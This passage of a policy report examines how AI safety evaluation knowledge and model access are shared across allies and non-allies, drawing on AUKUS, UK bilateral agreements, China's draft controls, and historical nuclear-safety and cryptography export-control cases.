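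Defence alliances do not explain how countries divided the work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Singapore, which is outside AUKUS, was a leader in all three exercises, while the United States did not join the third. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the third. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. The published records do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or lacked the means to do more.

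Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025. The network's main product since then has been a guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which members completed around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide explains how to choose an existing test, compare models fairly and check automatic scores against human judgement. It also gives general advice on bringing out a model's full ability, so the members did not treat all of that subject as secret.

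However, the guide leaves out most of the tests closest to dangerous capabilities, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do more than they could with an internet search. It also omits tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way, which matter most for alignment. The network may cover these later, and AISI says members will give particular attention to agents next.

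American methods also reach countries outside the pacts through this network, because the guide builds on a draft by NIST. But NIST (2026) said that CAISI, the American testing body, would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The network includes Kenya and Japan, so the United States can use it to spread its own standards. That gives the country a reason to share methods there even while it restricts access to models.

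### Britain's agreements with Australia and Germany

Britain signed an agreement with Australia, its AUKUS partner, on 25 May 2026. The two countries' institutes will share research findings and information on what frontier models can do, including in cyber attacks, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The agreement also allows for staff exchanges. The Australian Government says the institutes also aim to do joint research on measuring and managing risks.

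Germany, which is outside AUKUS, made a similar arrangement with the UK five weeks later. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany had decided to create its institute only on 8 June. In their joint statement of 30 June, the two countries promised to share best practice on evaluation, align research priorities and exchange expertise (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). Germany's minister called the cooperation "open by design" and noted that the EU's AI Office has its own responsibilities under EU law.

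The announcement with Australia is more explicit about sharing information on capabilities, but the difference is small. Britain also has a statement with Japan, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that promises closer work between the two countries' institutes through the network. These documents give little sign that AUKUS membership decides who can cooperate with UK AISI on testing methods.

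The Australian and German announcements include no promise of access to models. Britain's April 2024 agreement with the United States did include one, according to AISI, and later that year the two countries' institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Britain could offer less to Australia and Germany because the leading models belong to American companies.

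### Whether Britain can act as a bridge

Suppose an American company gives UK AISI an unreleased model in confidence, and the institute finds that the model can break into a well-defended network. Germany's institute asks for the details. Whether UK AISI may share them depends on the company's terms, export law and any agreement between the two governments.

The company's terms probably matter most. If the company supplied the model under a promise of confidentiality, UK AISI would normally need its consent to pass on the results before release.

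Export law would often be a smaller obstacle. A general description of the model's hacking ability should rarely need a licence for export to Germany or Japan, though working attack software might.

An agreement between the governments could set the terms for passing on confidential material. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is a useful comparison, although Britain is not a party to it. Under it, each side should treat what it receives as confidential. A side that intends to disclose something should try to give the other reasonable notice and tell the new recipient that the material is confidential. These terms are looser than the ITAR's retransfer rules, which require permission. But the memorandum is non-binding and does not authorise sharing security-classified information, and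 all exchanges must comply with national law.

UK AISI could therefore give Germany its own testing methods, as long as they contained none of the company's secrets. With the company's consent, it could also pass on a warning that the model was unusually good at hacking. The full conversations with the model would be harder to share. UK AISI could not simply let a German colleague use the model, and a German on a staff exchange would probably face the same limits.

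Britain seems willing to pass on what it learns. In April 2026, after UK AISI had evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to "learn some of the lessons" (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She said Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada. Such lessons can help another institute prepare its own tests, but they cannot replace examining the model.

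Britain also takes a risk by passing safety research to countries outside the pacts. If American officials thought that Britain shared its findings straight away with other governments, they would have another reason to delay British access to new models, as they reportedly tried to do in September.

### How Europe, Britain and Australia respond to restriction

Before the June order, Europeans were already worried about depending on American AI. In April, *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, warned that the EU and the United States were drifting into "managed interdependence", in which one side has more leverage and the two settle disputes through one-off bargains instead of a shared strategy. The paper blamed unpredictable American policy, divisions among EU members over China, and Washington's habit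 of giving too little weight to its allies' interests.

Calcara and Meyers gave the example of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put stricter limits on chip sales to Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states than to some other EU members. A NATO ally could therefore miss the top tier. They thought a grand agreement on AI was out of reach for now, and recommended regular talks, joint assessments of AI security risks and cooperation on older chips, where American and European interests are closer. Most of the paper is about chips and industry, but the joint risk assessments it recommends would also give Europeans some of the safety information they lack.

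The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper by the British researchers Andrew Rogoyski and Alan Woodward. They want governments to negotiate guaranteed access with each other and to run frontier models locally, beyond the reach of a "foreign kill switch". Open-weight models could serve as a fallback, but many of the best are Chinese. Rogoyski and Woodward warn that if the US government restricted those models at home and asked its allies to do the same, it would control both the main supply and the backup.

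British evaluators would also benefit from running a frontier model locally, because they could keep testing it if a foreign government cut off remote access. But the developer would have to let the model's weights leave the United States, which is a much bigger concession than a guarantee of remote access for testing.

Rogoyski and Woodward compare AI with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States would deny others its GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. Russia revived its system and China built one. The comparison supports the view that restricting access encourages rival systems, though Rogoyski and Woodward consider a British frontier model unrealistic.

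Australians disagree about how much a negotiated guarantee would be worth. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* supports Merchant's proposal to bargain with Washington and the AI companies, and says the immediate priority is to influence how the United States shares models with its allies. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* objects that, in the most critical areas, relying on negotiated access is "a risk, not a strategy".

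There is some evidence that trusted foreign bodies can bargain for access to a company's models. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* reports that Australian bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, negotiated access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in computer systems. But using a model to find such weaknesses is different from evaluating the model's own safety, and an intelligence agency may not share what it learns with civilian researchers.

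A guarantee could also go out of date quickly. In September Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, asked Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia, citing the country's membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as one of its attractions. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that companies keep replacing their models, so Australia could secure perfect access to one that is outdated within six months. To be useful to evaluators, a guarantee would have to cover future models and specify how early they could be tested before release.

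### China's draft controls

China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

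The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. A German researcher could therefore keep using a published Chinese method for detecting deception, or a model whose weights anyone can download. The draft also does not restrict access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so a foreign evaluator could still test a Chinese model on its developer's servers. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model abroad.

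The status of new safety work is less certain because it starts out unpublished. A Chinese researcher might want to send a foreign co-author an unfinished method or a private test result months before their paper appears. The American rules specifically protect manuscripts on their way to publication, but an exemption for technology that is "already public" does not obviously cover them. Much would depend on whether the final list named evaluation or safety techniques, or defined model technology broadly enough to include them.

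The draft offers simplified licensing for new open-source releases, which suggests that developers may need some form of permission before they first publish a restricted model. Outsiders rely on such releases. UK AISI has tested the hacking ability of open Chinese models, and Chen and colleagues tested their safety methods on several. Any delay in releasing new models would also delay work like this.

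Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk notes in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These rules could matter more to American safety researchers than AUKUS does, since China is their main source of foreign co-authors. Rivalry with the United States explains China's draft rules better than any defence pact does. Together, the two countries' controls could make private exchanges harder in both directions.

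### How far up the ladder civilian channels reach

| Rung | What non-members can get | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and methods | Published research and the network's guide | Details that evaluators withhold because they would help attackers |
| Test sets and tools | Inspect and public test sets | Private questions about weapons and hacking |
| Confidential results | General warnings, if the company and governments agree | Full reports and conversations with the model |
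| Access to an unreleased model | Individual arrangements with a company | A standing right to test before release |
| Model weights | Models whose developers publish the weights | The weights of leading closed models |

Defence pacts are therefore fairly unimportant on the first two rungs, because civilian channels give German and Japanese researchers most of what Australian researchers can get. These channels supply much less on the higher rungs, but AUKUS does not provide the missing access to commercial models. Even Britain had to wait for models in 2026, and neither its AUKUS membership nor its role as the network's coordinator gave it a right to test them.

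The network's published tests have used commercial and open models rather than military systems, and the agreements with Australia and Germany do not provide data on how a particular drone or sonar system fails. A Japanese laboratory that needs such data cannot get it from Inspect or a best-practice guide, whereas an authorised user in Adelaide may receive it without a licence.

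## What nuclear weapons cooperation shows

Since 1958 the United States has given Britain much deeper access to its nuclear weapons research than it has given any other country. Some knowledge about preventing accidental or unauthorised use of these weapons still reached countries outside that arrangement, including rivals.

### One ally inside

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs. But the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act) banned the United States from sharing its nuclear knowledge, according to a speaker in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK-US Co-operation on Using Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence* (2024). Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

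The two governments restored a full exchange with the Mutual Defence Agreement of 3 July 1958, after Congress loosened the law. According to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), both countries had already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". A British defence official, giving evidence for the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), said the signing came shortly after Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear weapon. Britain therefore regained full access only after showing that it could develop the weapons itself. This fits the argument that countries build rival systems when their allies shut them out, though Britain would probably have wanted its own bomb anyway.

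The Agreement let the two governments share classified information for defence planning, training, judging an enemy's nuclear capabilities, developing missiles and other delivery systems, and designing military reactors. A further clause covered information that would improve the other country's ability to design and make warheads. The United States also agreed to let Britain buy a complete submarine reactor plant. Neither country could give the other a nuclear weapon.

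Article VII barred each government from passing the other's secrets to a third country without the other's permission, unless the other had said that it had already given that country the same information. The supplying government could also specify which categories of people were allowed to see the information. If American scientists told their British colleagues about a fault in a warhead's safety devices, Britain could not warn France without Washington's permission. The retransfer rules for AUKUS are much the same.

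The current text is even closer to modern export control. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy*, which includes the amendments of July 2024, adds export-controlled technical data to the information the countries can exchange. Both governments must review anything that either side wants to publish using shared information. The amendments also removed the last remaining expiry date, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, so the whole Agreement now continues indefinitely.

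British officials believe the arrangement helps safety. Few people are qualified to work on these weapons, and one official told the International Agreements Committee that it was very valuable to have scientists on both sides of the Atlantic who could separately examine each other's problems. He also said the United States had no comparable agreement with any other country and, as far as he knew, had only a high-level dialogue with France. The alliance agreement published by the Dutch government site Overheid.nl (1965) let other NATO members receive some American atomic information, but only for specific individuals who needed it for NATO missions.

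### A lock that anyone could copy

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops there could have seized them. The earliest were little more than combination locks. Later versions were electronic and could disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

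The United States had good reason to want the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer might have fired at an American city. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech. Soviet engineers could then use it without American permission. Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the US government on nuclear strategy, thought a twelve-year-old could understand how the early locks worked within minutes of hearing the concept.

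The speech did not reveal how American engineers had built the lock into a warhead, details that an enemy could have used to look for a way around it. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, but its engineers could have thought of the idea themselves, so it is hard to know how much the speech helped.

### Hints to France and joint work with Russia

France, an American ally, tested its first bomb in 1960 without an arrangement like the one Britain had with the United States. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in *Foreign Policy* in 1989 that the United States had been secretly helping France since the early 1970s. American law restricted the sharing of weapon designs, so officials used what they called "negative guidance". French scientists described what they intended to do, and the Americans told them if they were on the wrong track.

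This help covered the performance of French missiles and warheads as well as their safety, so it is not a clear case of sharing only safety knowledge. Ullman relied heavily on interviews, which makes his account hard to check in detail, but it suggests that an ally outside the formal arrangement could still get help when the American president wanted to give it. France had no right to that help, and the secrecy kept the public from judging whether it was wise.

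American scientists used similar hints with Russia after the Cold War. They could sometimes warn their Russian colleagues that an approach would fail, without explaining what American laboratories had done instead. The two countries' weapons laboratories had already cooperated on other projects when their governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange in December 1994, and they worked together under that agreement until 2005.

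One project helped Russian scientists build an automated system that tracked the location and condition of nuclear weapons. The system was connected to the warheads, so it was much more sensitive than a fence or a camera around a storage site. Another project looked for a way to give disarmament inspectors evidence that a container held material from a real warhead. A full measurement of the container's radiation would have revealed secrets about the warhead's design.

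The scientists' answer was an "information barrier", which they demonstrated at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico in 2000. It worked in four steps:

1. The two sides agreed on a question, such as whether the plutonium in a container was of weapons grade.
2. A shielded instrument measured the radiation.
3. A computer inside the barrier compared the result with the agreed limit.
4. The inspector saw only "yes" or "no".

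A separate device shut the system down if it detected tampering. The two countries never used the barrier to verify a treaty, so it was never tested against a government determined to cheat. But it did show that an inspector can check safety without seeing all the underlying data. *The Singapore Consensus* proposes AI testing systems that follow the same principle by preventing evaluators from accessing a model's weights.

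### What China asked for and what it got

The fullest first-hand account of the Chinese case is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and campaigned for cooperation with China, so he has a stake in how people judge it. But he describes what went wrong and cites critical investigations.

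China built its first bombs largely by itself after the Soviet Union withdrew its help in the late 1950s. Hecker thinks the break put the Chinese programme on a more successful path than continued reliance on Moscow would have. But the programme still had serious safety problems decades later. In 1994 he and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents an accidental explosion starting at a single point from setting off a significant nuclear blast. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are harder to detonate by accident. The Chinese relied on careful handling instead.

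Chinese specialists asked Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, for help with permissive action links when he visited their test site in the early 1980s. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. He called the refusal very short-sighted. The officials' reason looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy law was a firmer obstacle.

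An exchange between American and Chinese laboratories began in the 1990s. Some accounts trace it to a State Department letter of July 1994, but Hecker writes that the letter only gave formal approval after more than a decade of visits between the two countries' scientists. He had wanted the exchange to include basic science and, eventually, the safety of the weapons themselves, but the State Department limited it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material.

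American and Chinese laboratories held their first workshops in 1996 and started joint projects the next year. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. The Americans brought equipment, including cameras, metal detectors and a barcode system, and a Chinese civilian institute provided the building. None of this required anyone to reveal how a warhead worked. Even so, a Chinese institute turned down a proposed experiment on detecting nuclear tests because it feared the Americans could use the results to work out the size of past Chinese explosions.

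Officials from six US government bodies supervised the exchange. Their supervision probably reduced the danger of leaks, but Hecker says the laboratories lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists, because the approved topics mostly concerned other people's work.

### How spying charges ended the exchange

In January 1999, a US House committee led by Christopher Cox completed a classified report that accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The exchange stopped in the political controversy that followed. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the US laboratories for several years.

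An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which examined the damage for US intelligence, found that China had obtained warhead secrets by spying. The panel thought China was more likely to have used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It did not recommend ending scientific contacts, but asked for a separate assessment of their drawbacks and benefits.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the workshops caused the main leak. The informant who revealed it approached the CIA in 1995, a year before the first workshop. Earlier visits to Los Alamos are harder to rule out as the source, although Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there.

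Hecker believes that Chinese scientists cared less about particular weapon secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, chose problems and did research. They may have learned these practices, which no secrecy rule covered, and China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories along American lines. If he is right, even a harmless project can strengthen a rival over time, which is an argument for restricting cooperation. Hecker draws the opposite conclusion, because the visits also gave the United States a rare view of the Chinese programme.

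Later attempts to revive the exchange failed because a Chinese general insisted on a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". The head of the US nuclear weapons agency could get the Bush administration to agree only that it had been legal.

Work with Chinese civilian institutes continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, China and the United States improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 China opened a nuclear security training centre developed with American help. Hecker believes that some of the knowledge from this work reached China's military sites through its civilian institute. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security by July 2026. Experts from both countries still met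 at the centre that month.

China's weapons institutes had also been working with Russia's since 1992, before the American exchange ended. The Russians seem to have concentrated more on weapons science than on security. After the American exchange ended, the United States had less influence over China's safety practices and knew less about them.

### Guards and equipment for Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might steal a Pakistani weapon. The *New York Times* reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan protect its arsenal. The aid included training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

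The Bush administration considered sharing permissive action links but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistan also feared that the devices might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable its weapons, and that American technicians would learn where it kept its warheads. So Pakistan accepted help that kept Americans away from its weapons and developed its own controls. The public record does not show how well the American equipment worked, because Pakistan limited what visitors could see.

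### Ding's explanation

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia to explain why the United States shared safety technology in some cases and withheld it in others. Ding accepts that politics matters, but argues that the technology itself also affects whether a transfer succeeds.

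Sharing a simple device requires little trust, because the United States can explain the principle and the other country's engineers can do the rest without revealing anything about their own weapons. A complex device has to fit a particular warhead, and much of the knowledge needed to build it comes from experience that engineers cannot easily write down. The two sides therefore have to talk at length, and each may let a secret slip. Ding argues that scientists who already know one another can manage these conversations better, because they have learned what they may discuss and how far they can trust a colleague's advice.

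| Case | Fit with Ding's explanation | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Good: the idea was simple enough to explain in public | Both countries feared an accidental war |
| Russia, 1994–2005 | Good: years of contact came before sensitive joint work | Russia was short of money, and both sides feared theft |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Mixed: the scientists had less experience of working together, but China also asked for simple locks | Secrecy law, and fear of spying |
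| Pakistan, after 2001 | Fairly good: trust was low and the locks had to fit secret weapons | Non-proliferation rules, and Pakistan's fear of sabotage |

China is the hardest case for the explanation. Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos intelligence specialist who visited Chinese nuclear sites, said that Chinese scientists asked for help with older kinds of lock in the early 1990s. If simple technology needs little trust, the United States should have been able to share these locks, but it refused. Hecker shows that the two countries' weapons scientists already had some contact. Five Chinese specialists visited Los Alamos in 1988, and Americans toured the Chinese test site in 1990. They had worked together much less than the Americans and Russians later did, but law and politics contributed at least as much to the refusals as any technical difficulty.

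Four cases are also too few to separate Ding's explanation from its rivals, especially since the United States was the supplier each time. Complex devices tend to be more secret, so it is hard to tell whether complexity or secrecy prevented a transfer. Even a successful transfer does not prove that the weapons became safer. Researchers would need records of accidents and near misses to know that, and nuclear states rarely release them.

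### How far the comparison with AI holds

In each of these cases, governments controlled the weapons and employed or funded the people who understood them. Private companies develop the leading AI models, however, and can refuse testers access even when two governments have agreed to it. Under a treaty like the 1958 one, the US government could therefore promise Britain the results of its own tests, but it could not promise access to a company's model unless American law required the company to cooperate.

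Nuclear weapon designs are secret by default under American law, but AI researchers usually publish their methods. Most outsiders therefore get general AI safety knowledge without anyone having to approve a speech like McNaughton's. Personal trust may also be easier to build, since American and Chinese researchers already write AI safety papers together. However, anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model on suitable computers, while someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build the weapon.

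Some AI safety methods also make a model more useful. Locks on bombs didn't pose this problem, because they add nothing to the explosion, but some other nuclear safety work did. China said it needed its last nuclear tests, in the 1990s, to make its warheads safer, and in July 1996 it claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives. The same series of tests also helped it design smaller and lighter warheads.

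Despite these differences, nuclear cooperation shows that a country can often share a safety idea without sharing the system it protects. The United States explained how the lock worked without revealing the warhead's design, and the information barrier gave inspectors an answer without showing them the measurements. Whether this approach works depends on what the shared knowledge reveals, so private companies can use it as well as state laboratories. It is least useful when the safety method itself makes a model more capable, or when outsiders must examine the model to know whether it is safe.

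American officials did this kind of sharing with outsiders through public speeches, informal hints, separate agreements and direct aid, not through the 1958 Agreement. AUKUS governments could do something similar with their own trials, such as publishing the method TORVICE used to find weaknesses in uncrewed vehicles while keeping secret the weaknesses an enemy could still exploit.

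## What export controls on cryptography show

Cryptography has more in common with AI than nuclear weapons do, because universities and private companies have done much of the important research in both fields. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 US law classed most encryption as a munition, so exporting it generally needed the State Department's permission. Officials feared that strong encryption abroad would stop the National Security Agency from reading the foreign communications it intercepted. Some developers avoided the controls by working in Canada, while companies that complied sold weakened products whose flaws later put Americans at risk.

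### The 1977 letter and the voluntary review of papers

In 1977 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, received a letter warning that presenting several papers on new encryption methods at its upcoming symposium could lead to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the sender, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. The IEEE went ahead, though faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

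Other officials used formal powers. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, not to reveal how his encryption device worked, and told him that doing so could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in 1978 after protests. In 1980 the NSA objected to two research proposals before the National Science Foundation, which supports university science. The foundation funded both, but one grant required the researcher to submit any result that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing it.

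A study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel then proposed a voluntary system. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and remained free to publish whatever the outcome. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried instead that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

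Wallerstein doubted that the system would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject thoroughly. AI safety research is much too large for one agency to read. A similar review might still work for a small part of it, such as techniques for getting weapons knowledge out of a model.

Inman later thought he had worried too much. In an interview quoted in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), he said he would have been more interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a scientific review had already found in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security.

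### How developers used Canada

Canada's ITAR exemption did not let Canadians freely re-export American material, as Bertrand (1999) pointed out on a software mailing list. Anyone who wanted to distribute strong encryption worldwide from Canada therefore had to write it without American code.

Spencer (2000), a developer of encryption software, described Canada's export controls as generally similar to the American rules, except that they exempted public-domain software. In *Canada allows crypto exports* (1996), Plumb reported what he had learned by filing applications to export encryption software from Canada.

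OpenBSD, a free operating system based in Calgary, cites Plumb's research on its website. The project says it includes encryption "because we can" and asks non-American cryptographers for help. According to *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (Keromytis, 1999), everyone who did its cryptographic work did so outside countries with restrictive laws. In 1997 OpenBSD became the first operating system to include IPsec, a set of methods for encrypting internet traffic. Its developers later produced OpenSSH, which lets people log in securely to distant computers and now runs on servers worldwide, including in the United States.

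FreeS/WAN, a project to bring IPsec to the Linux operating system, went further to avoid American law. Its *Cryptography Export Restrictions* says the project could not accept even small bug fixes from US citizens or residents, although Americans could report bugs on its public mailing list. This caution had a legal basis. Mondaq's *Canadian Export Controls on Encryption Products and Technology* says an American company needed a licence to send staff abroad to help foreigners develop encryption, even if the staff drew only on their own knowledge. Canadian engineers could give such help without a licence.

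FreeS/WAN kept its ban on American code after Washington relaxed the rules in 2000. Spencer argued that if the project accepted American code and Congress then tightened the law again, it would be extremely difficult to prove that all of that code had been removed. According to a message quoted by Oosthuysen (2002), a developer responsible for Linux's networking code called the ban unacceptable in 2002 because he was American and could not have maintained the software. Linux's developers wrote their own version of IPsec instead.

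These projects support the prediction that outsiders will build their own tools when a country restricts access. They also show that outsiders may exclude the restricting country's researchers and keep doing so after the restriction ends. A Japanese laboratory could similarly refuse American contributions to a test for military drones, to keep the test free of ITAR retransfer rules. But the developers of FreeS/WAN also opposed encryption controls on principle, so other groups might accept more legal risk.

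### From the ITAR to the EAR

In December 1996 the U.S. government moved encryption not designed specifically for military use from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. President Clinton's memorandum, published by the White House (1996), cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and its importance to the American economy, but also warned that criminals could use encryption. The U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) stressed that the move did not decontrol anything, and exporters still needed a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applied. Similarly, any AI items removed from the Munitions List through the State Department's 2026 review could face equally strict controls at Commerce.

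The EAR exempted other software that was publicly available, but *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), kept publicly available encryption software under control. Anyone could export a printed book of source code without a licence, but they needed one to export the same code on a disk. The bureau reasoned that it was controlling what the software could do, not the ideas in it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe exploited the exemption for printed code to rebuild PGP, an email encryption program, from scanned pages of its source code.

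The 1996 rule made it easier for companies to export products with weaker encryption. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. For two years, companies could also export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop or sell "recoverable" encryption, which let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible keys. The table shows how long a computer would take to try every possible key at a billion keys a second. On average, it would find the right one after trying half of them.

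| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | About 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | About 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

A product with 56-bit encryption might keep out a curious neighbour, but not a foreign intelligence service. A thousand computers, each testing a billion keys per second, could try every 56-bit key in 20 hours, and people could build something close to this at the time. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

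### Code as speech

Two academics challenged the controls under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his paper about it, its source code, or plain-English instructions. After he sued, the department said the paper had never needed a licence.

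In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence before publication was a "prior restraint", which the US Constitution rarely allows. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, no firm deadline applied once a case reached the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges gave no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly.

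The court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. After the government relaxed its rules in 2000, the court sent the case back to the lower court. Bernstein lost in 2003 because the judge found he no longer had standing to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its export restrictions would reduce it. The judges did not decide whether it had done so, and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the government's amended export rules.

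Neither case produced a lasting ruling against export controls on encryption. Both cases would still help a researcher who needed a licence to publish the code for an AI evaluation, because people read such code to learn how the test works. They offer less support for a free-speech argument against an order like the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, because model weights are numbers for a computer to run and resemble object code more than source code.

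### The relaxation of 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* ended most of the restrictions on exporting encryption in January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers in nearly every country. Developers could publish open-source encryption code without a review if they told the bureau where to find it. Sales to foreign governments often still needed a licence, and seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained off limits.

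Under the rules described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States. This is a useful precedent for the safe harbour that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biosecurity tests, because it removed a deemed-export problem for one field without changing the general rule. It was narrower than their proposal in one way, since it covered company employees but not independent evaluators.

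In October the US government made it still easier to export encryption products to the EU and eight other countries, including Australia, Japan and Switzerland. It explained in the Federal Register that the change would keep American companies from losing business after the EU eased its own controls. These countries therefore benefited largely because of commercial competition, and they did not have to belong to a military pact. Even for them, the easier terms did not cover "cryptanalytic" products, which break codes.

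FreeS/WAN's developers suspected that the January change was an attempt to escape the Bernstein case. Companies' lost sales and the spread of foreign encryption were also good reasons to relax the rules, so it is hard to say how much the courts or the researchers' arguments contributed.

### How export-grade settings endangered Americans

Export controls led to weak encryption settings that outlasted the controls. In the 1990s, American software often supported both strong and "export-grade" encryption so that an American website could communicate with a foreign customer's weaker browser. Many websites still accepted the export-grade settings in 2015, when researchers found two ways to exploit them.

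Both attacks targeted the first step of a secure connection, when the browser and website use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key. Export-grade versions limited the public keys to 512 bits. An attacker breaks these keys by solving a mathematical problem, not by trying every possibility, so their length cannot be compared with that of a 40-bit or 56-bit key.

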